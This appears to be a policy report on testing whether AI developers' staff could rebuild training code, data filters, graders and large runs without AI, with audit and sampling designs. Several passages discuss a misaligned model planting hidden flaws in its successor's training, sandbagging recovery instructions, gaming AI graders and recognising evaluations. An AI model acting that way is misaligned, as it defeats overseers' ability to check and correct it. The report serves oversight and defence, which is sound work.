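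*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, comes closer to measuring ability. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The engineers completed coding tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on understanding the library's concepts, reading code that used it and finding errors.

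The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had worked without it. The gap was 0.74 times the typical spread of scores, a measure called the standardised effect size. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 77% of the engineers who worked without AI would have beaten the other group's average. With so few participants, the true effect size could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill staff would need if they had to repair a component themselves. The group with AI finished the coding about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

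Scores also seemed to depend on how the engineers used the assistant. Those who left most of the coding or debugging to it typically scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65% or more. These groups were very small, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the stronger ones may have asked better questions.

Shen and Tamkin measured how well people learned something new, so their results are weak evidence about whether experienced engineers forget what they already know. The study is most relevant to staff who first met a component after agents had taken over the work on it. Those staff may be unable to rebuild it because they never learned how, and giving them time to refresh old skills would not help.

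In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues more broadly that an organisation's skills may not return when it withdraws an AI system, because skilled people have left and the rest have lost practical knowledge and confidence. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper is conceptual. Its two main cases, a hiring tool at Amazon and a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, include no measurements of staff skills before and after.

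Changes in hiring could strengthen or weaken these skills. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than before, and that its hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and implementation. Hiring fewer juniors should leave the company with a larger proportion of people who learned to program before AI could do it for them. But as those people leave, their replacements may have had much less practice at building things without AI.

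No study appears to have measured how quickly experienced AI engineers regain their speed after losing AI. METR's experiment offers some indirect encouragement. If AI cut the time on the returning developers' tasks by 18%, the same tasks would take only about 1.2 times as long without it, which does not suggest that these developers had forgotten how to program. But they had picked the tasks and were working on their own projects. The experiment also gave them regular practice without AI, which an engineer at an AI developer may not have had for months.

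Some of that engineer's colleagues may be practicing on their own initiative. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, some staff said they occasionally solved a problem without Claude to keep their skills sharp.

A reconstitution test could measure whether engineers recover their skills if it lasted long enough. Engineers who are rusty should get faster between the first week and the third, while those who lack the knowledge will probably stay stuck. A test of only a few days would end before the organisers could tell the two groups apart.

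## AI inside the tools and the training recipe

If a company takes away its engineers' AI assistants for a month, AI remains in much of what they work with. Agents may have written the training code they launch and the dashboards they watch, and earlier models may have written, filtered or graded the data. "Without AI" can therefore mean three different things, and the organisers choose one when they write the No-AI rule. In the table, each rule includes the bans in the rows above it.

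| No-AI rule | What it forbids | What it costs | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistants | Chat assistants, coding agents and AI code reviewers | Slower work: roughly 860 to 2,250 lost days for 100 people over 30 days | Staff can work unaided with the tools and data they already have |
| No unread tools | AI-written software that nobody on the staff has understood or rewritten | Time to read, explain or replace that software | Staff could repair their tools, or replace any they stopped trusting |
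| No AI in the recipe | Data that models wrote or filtered, and models that grade or give feedback during training | New data, filters and graders, and a training run to try them | Staff could make a model without help from earlier ones, though probably a weaker model |

The right rule depends on the emergency. If a serving failure cuts off the assistants for two days, the training code still runs, even if a model wrote it. Banning assistants therefore comes close to real conditions, though the same failure could also stop the AI judges that filter data and grade solutions. A government order to shut down a model could stop those judges for months. But if the company suspects that a model planted flaws in its work, staff can no longer trust the code or data it produced, and a test that banned only assistants would leave both in use.

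### Code that nobody has read

AI now writes most new code at the leading developers. According to statements cited by Bodkin and colleagues, Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code as of May 2026, Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave a figure of 80% in an interview, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave 75% in a speech. Chan and colleagues, writing earlier in 2026, put Google's share at 50%. The companies may count differently, and their staff also run older code that people wrote.

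People may still read the code when AI writes a high share of it. Pichai said that Google's engineers approve what AI generates. At OpenAI, a researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff who had used the company's GPT-6 Astra model had "no choice but to ask another astra to read/use the outputs". According to Bodkin and colleagues, who quote the post, he called this recent and thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. In another post, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy"*, he predicted that many developers would soon admit they no longer fully understood the code they submitted. He expected the resulting failures to be harder to debug than usual, but thought someone would eventually fix them. A reconstitution test would check whether a person could do so.

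Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more, writes in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that colleagues throughout OpenAI increasingly rely on models "even to perceive the world". But he also thinks AI has sped up coding far more than it has sped up designing experiments, interpreting ambiguous results or deciding what to scale up. If he is right, staff may still understand the reasons behind the training recipe but know much less about the software that carries it out.

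These are the impressions of two people at one company. Bodkin and colleagues provide broader but less direct evidence from 2,135 public repositories for AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors increased the amount of code they submitted by a median of 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the 2024 rate on changes with detectable AI use and to 46% on the rest. Reviewers still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable AI use, so review continued but apparently became more superficial. However, comments are only a rough guide to attention, and frontier developers' private code may look different.

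OpenAI also uses AI to review code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes a reviewer that checks every internal pull request (a proposed change to the company's code). About 80% of the reactions to it were positive, but Trębacz warns that developers may rely on it too much and that models may learn to game its checks. Organisers would have to switch this reviewer off under a rule against assistants, so even the mildest of the three rules would test whether people can still review code well enough to catch faults.

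### Training code, kernels and dashboards

Staff have to find the AI-written tools that nobody understands before they can stop using them. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 81-page system card, the safety document published with the model, does not mention this. OpenAI's staff presumably know more, but an outside auditor who relied on the system card would not know to ask about Sol's contribution.

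Kirgis and colleagues also gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors firmly rejected the resulting research. If developers find the same division of labour convenient, people will keep choosing the research questions and judging the answers without having had to understand a growing share of the experimental code.

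Chip-level code is easier to replace. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, directly on a chip. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that searches through programs proposed by language models, had made one of Gemini's kernels 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Staff who did not understand the new kernel could go back to the old one, and losing that 1% would add about $2.6 million to the cost of a $260 million run. They could also check the new kernel without understanding it, by running both versions on the same numbers and comparing the results.

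Monitoring tools are harder to check this way, because people use them to find things they do not already know. OpenAI's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (2026) describes how Aidan McLaughlin, a researcher at the company, has the coding tool Codex build interactive displays of training data. He searches them for hidden patterns that might suggest new training methods. A display that silently dropped some of the data could mislead him, and he would have no older display to compare it with. But a display is a fairly simple program, so an engineer could probably write a plain version by hand in days.

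Evaluation software can have faults that its owners do not suspect. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional team whose software runs experiments, scores the resulting models and passes the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the team leader says the software excludes it. The code actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could be chosen as the best. The team can explain the overall design and the reasons for it, and a colleague finds the fault as soon as the auditor asks to see the code. A month without assistants might never have exposed the fault, because the software would have kept running.

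Reading all the code would take a lot of time. If an engineer can read and check 200 lines an hour, a component with 200,000 lines of unread code would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's time, and rewriting it would probably take much longer. Questioning staff about a sample takes far less time than reading everything. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 22 of their audits would take about 150 hours of staff time and 1,000 hours of auditors' time, not counting the auditors' introduction to the company. If one piece of work in ten would fail, that many audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. Developers can therefore reasonably cite the time involved for not rewriting every tool, but it is a poor reason to leave AI-written tools out of a test altogether.

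### Models that help to train the next model

A rule against AI in the training recipe goes further, because it removes ingredients of the product. Frontier developers publish little about their recipes, so the best figures come from somewhat older reports on other models. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a small model whose pre-training mix was 40% synthetic data and 15% rewritten web text. Chan and colleagues note that synthetic data is becoming more important in AI research and development.

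Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 compares two versions trained during the model's development, one ten times on the same encyclopedia text and the other once on each of ten AI-written rephrasings of it. The first answered 23.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly, and the second answered 28.9%. Staff without rephrased text would lose some of that gain, or would need more original text to make up for it.

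Developers also use models to choose which natural data to keep. For Llama 3, Meta had Llama 2 label whether web documents met its quality requirements, then trained a smaller classifier, which needed less computing power, to reproduce those labels. People could not take over this work by reading, because 10 trillion words would take about 370,000 working years at 250 words a minute. Staff could instead write simple rules, such as discarding pages with few complete sentences, but those rules would keep a different set of documents.

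AI can generate nearly all the material used in post-training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) states that models generated over 98% of the data used at this stage. To match that volume without AI, people would have had to produce about fifty times as many examples as they did. Toner and colleagues report that an employee of a frontier company was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments, far more than he could have made himself. If an engineer needed two days to build each one by hand, a thousand would take about nine working years.

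Grading raises the same difficulty. If a reinforcement learning run produces a million attempts that need judging for quality, and a person spends three minutes on each, the grading takes 50,000 hours, or about 28 working years. Ordinary programs can grade some tasks, for example by checking whether code passes its tests. Staff who could grade only with people and ordinary programs would therefore have good reason to train more on programming and mathematics and less on tasks such as writing or giving advice. Their model would probably have different strengths as a result.

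For this reason, a training run under the strictest rule is a new research project. Staff would have to find a new mix of data, filters and graders, and settings that suit them, rather than follow the old recipe with fewer tools. If the new model turned out worse than the company's current one, the organisers could not tell whether the staff had made mistakes or whether any team would have done as badly without AI-made data. They could find out by having a second team, with AI assistants, follow the same AI-free recipe, but that would roughly double the computing bill.

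It is unclear what the strictest rule should forbid. Meta's small classifier is an AI model, though far weaker than today's assistants, and it was trained using a larger one. Public web text now includes a great deal of unlabelled AI writing. A company preparing for a compromised model could use a narrower rule, under which staff discard everything that model wrote, filtered or graded but keep the work of older models they still trust. This would be much easier than giving up all AI-made data, if the company had recorded which model produced what.

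### Tests that AI helps to prepare

A test also needs instructions, a task and a way to grade the result, and organisers may well ask an AI agent to produce all three. The instructions may not already exist, because staff have less reason to write and maintain their own explanation of a system when an AI assistant will explain it on request. Toner and colleagues quote an Anthropic publication in which new data scientists give Claude Code the whole codebase to learn how the parts of their data systems depend on one another. The company has used Claude Code in place of conventional data catalogues.

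A test can still be useful if the staff follow AI-written instructions. If an agent leaves out a step and the staff get stuck, the organisers learn that the instructions are inadequate. Staff who succeed have shown that they can do the work with those instructions, but they may not be able to write such instructions themselves. If they then discovered that the model was misaligned, they would have to doubt every line. A company could partly avoid this by having a person rewrite the instructions from memory before the test and comparing the two versions.

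Grading the rebuilt components is a more serious problem. Organisers will often compare a rebuilt component's output with the original's. If an agent wrote the original post-training grader and gave it a hidden bias, a fair replacement would disagree with it on exactly the cases where the bias affected the grade. Organisers who counted every disagreement as an error would mark the staff down for removing the bias. To avoid this, they would need some cases for which people had independently decided the right answer.

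They might also ask a model to judge the staff's work. AI judges can be strict. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers never accepted the agents' papers over dozens of rounds, and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds OpenAI's newer Astra model very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. If an agent revised its recovery instructions until an AI grader approved them, the instructions could look complete and still omit something a person would need.

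A model may also sandbag, meaning it deliberately does worse work than it could. Mowshowitz lists this among the concerns that users of the newer Astra must have. A model that sandbagged while preparing a reconstitution test could write poor instructions, and the organisers might blame the staff for the resulting failure.

This is one commentator's warning, and nobody appears to have tested whether a model would sandbag when writing recovery instructions. A trial beforehand would give only limited reassurance. Transformer reported in September that GPT-6 Astra often recognises when someone is evaluating it, and that the independent evaluator Apollo Research thought this made its own tests of the model much less useful. Selsam fears that models may already be close to systematically biasing their advice about alignment.

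Using AI to prepare materials is already normal, even among people who want to check what humans can do unaided. Bodkin and colleagues used Claude Fable to generate their fictional examples, then edited them. Under their proposal, auditors may use AI to study a piece of work but must question the staff and grade the answers from their own understanding. The same division would suit a reconstitution test. An agent could draft the materials, as long as someone who could have written them checks each one and a person decides the result.

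### Why developers will probably ban only assistants

Developers that adopt reconstitution tests will probably choose the rule against assistants, because they can enforce it by suspending accounts and checking usage logs. They have no comparable record of which tools their staff understand, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no frontier developer that publishes any measure of that understanding. The rule also leaves the product unchanged, so staff can continue useful work during the test.

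Developers could reasonably defend this choice by pointing out that nobody rewrites a compiler to prove they understand it. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a chip carries out. Very few programmers could build a good one, but nobody concludes that the rest cannot program. Toner and colleagues report that some observers already make a similar comparison, seeing AI research tools as a mundane advance, much like the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

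Programmers have good reasons to trust compilers whose code they have never read. A published standard usually defines what the source code should mean. The same source and settings normally give the same result, and a mature compiler has many users who report its faults. Programmers can often compile the same source with a second compiler and compare how the resulting programs behave. Even so, Chan and colleagues note that compiler bugs, though rare, can cause subtle problems.

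Some AI-written software deserves similar trust. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Paul Dix on a project in which AI wrote a million lines of code and refined them over a couple of months. The resulting program is reliable and now runs on millions of developers' machines. The AI was translating existing software into another programming language, so it could check its work against the original. Dix argues that AI can produce highly complex software that works if people direct it properly and build a verification system. Gemini's faster kernel fits this description, as does training code that has gone unchanged for a year and reproduces the loss curves of earlier runs. Requiring staff to rewrite such tools would waste their time.

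The comparison is much weaker for a tool that an agent rewrote last week, because few people have used it and its faults have had little time to appear. It is weaker still for a reward signal or a safety evaluation, because there may be no original for comparison and no agreed definition of the right output. Staff can check that a new grader runs and gives consistent scores, but they need to understand it to judge whether it rewards the right thing.

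Programmers who ignore a compiler's output still read and write the source code, which states exactly what the program should do. When an agent writes the source code, a person may have written only a short request in English. The request leaves most of the details open, and the same agent may fill them in differently the next day. An engineer who has read only the request therefore knows much less about the program than one who has read the source.

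In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to a program. The compiler also inserts this sabotage into every new version of itself, and none of it appears in the source code. A misaligned model that tampered with its successor's training would create a similar problem. Staff could read all the code they had written and still miss the flaw, because it would be in the tools or data that came from the model.

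The defence is therefore sound if a company wants to know whether it could work through an outage, but not if it wants to know whether it could recover from a model it no longer trusts. A company that bans only assistants can honestly report that its staff kept development running without them, but it has little basis for claiming that those staff could rebuild the development process.

The test could drift even if the wording of its rule stayed the same, though choosing the mildest rule from the start would not itself be drift. Suppose a company has 10 million lines of code, all written by people, and adds a million lines a month, 80% of them written by AI. If it deletes nothing, AI will have written 44% of its code after one year and 56% after two. The staff could pass the same test under the same rule each year, but with more AI-written code supporting them each time. Organisers could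 show this by publishing, with each result, how much of the software used in the test was written by AI and how much of that AI-written code someone on the staff could explain.

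## Test designs that keep the hard components in

A developer can write rules that make a reconstitution test harder to narrow, shorten or rehearse. Each rule has a drawback, and a developer determined to pass can evade most of the rules.

### Who chooses the components

METR's developers held back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI, and staff at an AI company could do the same if they chose what to be tested on. An outsider's choice removes that opportunity. Suppose three of a company's twelve components would fail without AI, and an outsider draws four of the twelve at random. Of the 495 possible draws, 126 contain only sound components, so the chance of catching at least one failure is

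1 − 126/495 ≈ 75%.

If the developer picks four of the nine sound components, the chance is zero, although the staff do roughly the same amount of work.

| Components drawn | Chance of catching at least one failure if three would fail | Chance of catching it if only one would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 17% |
| 4 | 75% | 33% |
| 6 | 91% | 50% |
| 8 | 98% | 67% |

A random draw is much more likely to show that a company has a problem than to find every problem. Fewer than 2% of draws of four would include all three failing components, so a company that fails on one should test the rest before assuming they work.

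The company can still get around the draw by shortening the list. If large-scale training is one of the three components that would fail and the company declares it out of scope, the chance of catching a failure drops to 1 − 126/330, or about 62%. If the company removes all three, the chance is zero. The outsider therefore has to approve the list as well as draw from it. The outsider also has to draw from the items within each component, because a company with fifty graders could otherwise offer the simplest one for rebuilding.

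An organiser who knows where staff rely most on AI can do better than a purely random draw. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how far AI has automated each category of research task, and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. They intend these reports to warn governments, but an organiser could also use them to see where people have had the least practice. If the three failing components are among the five most automated, drawing two from those five and two from the remaining ten catches at least one failure 90% of the time. If the reports are misleading and all three lie outside the top five, the chance is only 53%, so some of the draw should stay random.

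Choosing a good task takes expertise that the outsider will need months inside the company to acquire. Without it, the organisers will have to ask the company's own engineers to set the task, which is how the guards at Y-12 got the answers to their test in advance.

### Short notice and ordinary staff

Short notice limits rehearsal and leaves agents no time to write instructions for the people about to lose them. Some US regulators hide tests inside ordinary work. Pistillo and colleagues cite airport screeners, whose X-ray screens sometimes show fictitious weapons, and clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples.

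A company can't hide a reconstitution test in this way, because staff will notice that their AI is gone, but it can withhold the date and the components until the last moment. Staff might know that a test will start sometime that quarter and get one day's notice. The test could then fall on the morning of a major training run, so managers need some right to postpone it. They could use that right every quarter, with a good reason each time. Allowing only one postponement a year, and having the outsider set the new date, would limit this.

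The choice of team also needs a rule. *Twelve Quick Tips for Managing IT Disasters in Small Research Software Teams* (2026) recommends giving the newest team member the recovery checklist and a test copy they can safely break, then asking them to follow the checklist without help. Each point where they get stuck reveals a gap in the documentation or automation that an expert might fill from memory without noticing.

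Random selection has a similar effect in a larger group. If only two of twenty engineers know how to rebuild a grader, a manager who picks the team will include at least one of them. That team may well pass, and the company will not learn how much it depends on those two people. A team of three drawn at random would include at least one of them only 28% of the time.

In a real emergency, managers could reasonably expect to call those two engineers, but the engineers might have left or be needed on several components at once. A test can cover both possibilities if a randomly drawn team starts the work, the experts join only when the team gets stuck, and the organisers record when that happens. The report should also describe the team's experience. Chan and colleagues ask for this in experiments that compare people working with and without AI, because the difference AI makes depends on people's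 skill. Absences can easily undermine the random draw, so the organisers should record every replacement and the reason for it.

Nuclear plants avoid selection by testing every licensed reactor operator. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes the US rules, which require each licence holder to take an operating test every year. To stay active, an operator must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming the role.

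An AI developer could ask the 30 people responsible for its hard components to work without AI for three days a quarter. If AI makes them 2.5 times as productive, the company would lose 30 × 3 × 0.6 = 54 person-days of normal output each quarter. The exercise would measure their skills and help preserve them. The company would have to keep records of these days, though. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, and three years later government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

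### Exclusions with expiry dates

A public register could list every component, when staff last rebuilt or ran it without AI, and at what scale. For each component left out, it would give a reason and the date the exclusion expires. The register would cost very little, and it would address the failure at TSB, where the people approving the move never learned that the load test had covered only one data centre.

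METR's investigation of Anthropic is a partial model. The company could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to say that information had been redacted and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are.

In an earlier METR project, gaps could go unnoticed more easily. During the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could withdraw silently any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. A register published only after a successful test could hide gaps in the same way. If the company publishes the full list before the first test, readers will be able to see when a result is missing.

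Developers could also write "operational reasons" beside an exclusion and renew it every year. A stricter register would allow one renewal and then record the component as failed. Developers might object that the entries would help rivals or attackers. A date and a sentence about chip availability reveal almost nothing about a training recipe, but a list of components that staff can't rebuild is more sensitive. A developer could reasonably give that list to its auditors and publish only the number of failures.

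### How often to retest

Random draws leave some components untested for a long time. If an outsider draws four of the twelve each quarter, each component has a (2/3)⁴, or roughly 20%, chance of going a year without a test, so on average two or three of the twelve would. A strict rotation would cover all twelve in three quarters, but staff would know the last four in advance. A reasonable compromise is to draw at random and automatically add any component that has gone a year without a test. Staff would sometimes know a test was coming, but they would still have to maintain the skill or relearn it.

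The right interval between tests depends on how quickly skills fade. Gan and Gan calculate that a team losing 10% of its ability each period must start about 37% above the required level to still meet it three periods later (1.372 × 0.9³ ≈ 1). They chose the 10% for illustration, and nobody has measured the rate for AI engineers. The closest evidence they cite is an observational study of colonoscopy. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures done without AI, down from 28.4% before. Changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of the fall.

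Gan and Gan's model also suggests that a company should fix the interval between tests in advance. They simulate organisations that weigh the cost of training people to find errors against the harm from errors that get through. With a mediocre automated checker, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With an excellent checker, the organisation catches 99.3% while the checker works, but it lets routine practice lapse and catches only 21.5% when the checker fails. Practice lapses because it becomes less worthwhile as the checker improves, not because anyone is careless. A developer that reviewed its testing schedule each year on costs and benefits would have the same reason to test less often as its AI got better.

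### Covering large-scale work

A test can include large-scale training most cheaply by withholding AI during a training run that the company needs anyway. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) uses a similar method in a computer simulation, switching the AI off at intervals to measure what people can do alone. It tracks the change between intervals because the combined performance of people and AI can stay high while people's own ability declines. A developer could compare how long staff take to diagnose faults without AI across successive training runs.

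A ten-day test without AI may include no serious faults. If a training run has twelve serious faults scattered at random over 120 days, the expected number in a ten-day window is one, and the chance of none is e⁻¹, or about 37%. Gan and Gan recommend planting errors where natural ones are too rare. Planting them in a model intended for sale would be reckless, but staff could copy a saved checkpoint, continue training the copy on a small part of the cluster, and try to find a fault that the organisers had put in its data.

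The outsider should choose the test dates so that managers can't pick a quiet fortnight, and in some years the dates should include a launch. Managers must be free to protect the run, so the rules should let them restore AI at any time but count that as a failure of the component. If restorations aren't counted as failures, the company's record will contain only the test periods in which nothing went wrong.

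A test should last as long as the emergency it simulates. Gan and Gan argue that an exercise should cover the whole period until help could arrive, instead of relying on "an impressive demonstration with every resource available". For a developer that no longer trusts its current model, help might mean an older model that staff have checked. If checking it would take six weeks, a ten-day test would leave most of the emergency untested.

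When a company has no suitable run planned, it can combine a complete scaled-down run with full-scale tests of single components. The scaled-down run removes AI from the whole process at once, and the full-scale tests cover the difficulties that depend on size. For a model like GPT-4.5, a run at 1% of the compute plus a week of full-scale training from a checkpoint would cost about $26 million, or 7% of the cost of repeating the full run.

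In a one-day test, staff would load the training code they had rebuilt for the small run onto the full cluster and try to keep it running. A cluster of 63,000 chips would have about 30 interruptions that day at the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, and the test would cost about $3.2 million.

This combination fails if the company picks components that are no harder at full size, or if AI agents repair the code between the two tests. The rules should name training code, cluster operation and large-scale training as the components to test at scale, and apply the No-AI rule to the rebuilt code until both tests are over. Even then, nobody will have tried making weeks of decisions about a large run without any AI.

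### Comprehension audits

The comprehension audit proposed by Bodkin and colleagues is the most detailed published design for testing AI developers' staff without AI. It is an oral examination on work that staff have already done. The auditors choose a "contribution", such as changing the training recipe or adding a new dataset. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is accountable for all of it, even if agents wrote every line.

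The auditors first study the code, experiments and decision records without telling the people responsible. They then notify the team and hold a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, soon enough that nobody has time to learn the material from scratch. The team's managers decide who attends, but the auditors can also require anyone else who played a significant part to come. Staff explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. If they learned something only after finishing the work, they have to say so.

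Each important aspect needs at least one person present who can answer questions about it. Staff need a thorough understanding of the design, code and process, and good familiarity with their findings and analysis. They do not have to explain why the finished model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field fully can.

Auditors give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, including releases to its own staff, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. If the meeting does not take place in time, the auditors record "Unable to Assess" and the same hold applies until the meeting happens, so a team cannot avoid the hold by being too busy.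 Appeals do not lift the hold. However, the company's own engineering and research leaders would enforce it unless a law gave someone else that power.

The number of audits needed follows from a short calculation. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. To catch at least one failure with probability P, the auditors need

n ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f).

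For a 25% failure rate and 99% detection, the right-hand side is just over 16, so they need 17 audits. Bodkin and colleagues consider this a modest number for one quarter.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for 50% detection | Audits for 90% detection | Audits for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen passes would be good evidence against a failure rate of 25%, but a company with a 5% failure rate would also pass all seventeen about 42% of the time. The calculation assumes that auditors choose at random, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognised only four in five, they would need 21 audits instead of 17. If the failures were concentrated in one team, the auditors would need to sample every team.

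One argument for these audits is that human code review has declined in public AI projects, where reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to less than half the early-2024 rate. Formal review declined most steeply for 42 accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of those accounts' accepted changes in early 2024 and about 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the June figure was 44%, so part of the fall reflects a change in which projects the data covers. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume and did not establish how much they used AI.

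Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a frontier developer. The proposed pilot would take two auditors about three months and would not bind the company to pause anything. It would partly test whether two auditors who grade the same team separately agree at least 90% of the time. If the pilot found few gaps, staff might understand their work, or the audits might be poor at detecting ignorance.

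Bodkin and colleagues also recognise the risk that AI companies will "progressively weaken" the audits to stay ahead of rivals, which is close to the forecast of drift. They hope independent auditors and published results will reduce this risk, and think binding rules for all competitors would reduce it most. They add that companies also compete on safety, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Neither agreement covers testing what staff understand.

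### Explaining a component and rebuilding it

An engineer who knows a grader's design and weaknesses might explain it perfectly and still be unable to write a new one in two weeks without AI, because rebuilding also requires fluent programming and the patience to find one's own mistakes. A good programmer could also write a sound replacement without knowing why the old grader gave certain answers, and so be unable to say which past models the old grader had affected.

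In one of Bodkin and colleagues' fictional cases, a team passes an audit despite an engineer's poor scientific judgement. The engineer sees a benchmark score swing by six points, runs the test again on another machine, gets a normal result and publishes it. The engineer logged the anomaly as unresolved but never entered it in the bug tracking system, and under questioning can't justify discarding the first result. The team still passes because the audit tests whether people understand what they did, including its flaws, and the auditors address poor judgement in their recommendations. In a reconstitution test, the same poor judgement could ruin the rebuilt component.

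Audits take much less staff time than rebuilds. Four people in a ninety-minute meeting use six hours, while three engineers rebuilding a grader for two weeks use 240. A company could hold forty audits in the staff time of one rebuild and use them to decide which components to rebuild. Failing an audit is a strong sign that staff would struggle to repair the component, but passing is a much weaker sign that they could rebuild it, so an audit should not replace a rebuild in the register.

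Some components consist largely of checking other work, and organisers can test that ability directly with planted errors. Gan and Gan recommend recording false alarms as well, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. They combine the two in a standard index of sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of clean cases wrongly flagged).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. In one of their examples, reviewers wrongly flag 5% of clean cases with or without an automated checker. They catch 91.1% of errors with the checker and 50.0% without it, so d′ falls from 2.99 to 1.65 when it is removed. A test with 100 flawed and 100 clean cases would measure the unaided d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to detect a gap of this size, but probably not a small decline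 from one quarter to the next.

### A test report, marked up

The following report is invented. Every sentence in it could be true.

> From 7 to 11 September, our staff completed a reconstitution exercise without AI assistance. We selected participants for their expertise and gave them a preparation pack in August. They rebuilt a data filter, a capability evaluation and a post-training grader, and trained a small model with our standard recipe. Large-scale training was out of scope for operational reasons. The rebuilt grader agreed with the original on 96% of cases. The exercise confirms that our staff can continue frontier development without AI.

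| Statement | What it reveals | What an adequate report would say |
|---|---|---|
| "From 7 to 11 September" | Five days is short enough for staff to live off earlier work, and the company may have chosen a quiet week. | "The auditor set the length at 30 days in January and chose the start date. Staff had one day's notice. We did not postpone." |
| "without AI assistance" | The No-AI rule is missing, so AI may still have filtered data or helped colleagues. | "We switched off chat assistants, coding agents and AI reviewers for participants and everyone they consulted. The AI judges that filter data stayed on." |
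| "selected participants for their expertise and gave them a preparation pack" | The test was staged. | "The auditor drew nine names from the 64 engineers who work on these components. We replaced one, who was on leave. An expert joined the grader team on day 12." |
| "a data filter, a capability evaluation and a post-training grader" | The test was partial, and the company may have chosen the components it expected to pass. | "The auditor drew four of our twelve components. Staff rebuilt the filter, the evaluation and the grader. They did not finish the practice environments." |
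| "trained a small model" | The size is missing, so the run may have been too small to cause any trouble. | "The run used 1% of the compute of our latest full run. Staff recovered from two hardware failures." |
| "out of scope for operational reasons" | The company left out a hard component without a usable reason or an end date. | "We have not tested large-scale training without AI since March 2025, because the cluster was training a product. This exclusion expires on 31 March 2027 and we cannot renew it." |
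| "agreed with the original on 96% of cases" | If an AI agent wrote the original, agreement could mean that both graders share a fault. | "Three people graded 200 cases without seeing either grader's scores. The new grader agreed with them on 91% and the original on 88%." |
| "can continue frontier development without AI" | The conclusion goes far beyond the components tested, which invites false assurance. | "Staff rebuilt three of the four components drawn. We do not know whether they could rebuild the other eight, or run a full-size training run without AI." |

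## Outside requirements and real interruptions

All the rules for keeping hard components in a test depend on a company agreeing to them and not changing its mind. A law could make them mandatory. An outage or a government order could also test the staff, whether or not anyone had planned a test.

### What current laws ask for

No current law or code appears to require a developer to find out what its staff can do without AI. The European Union's rules probably come closest. Developers can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the Commission. The Commission's powers to demand information or recall a model begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code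 of Practice*.

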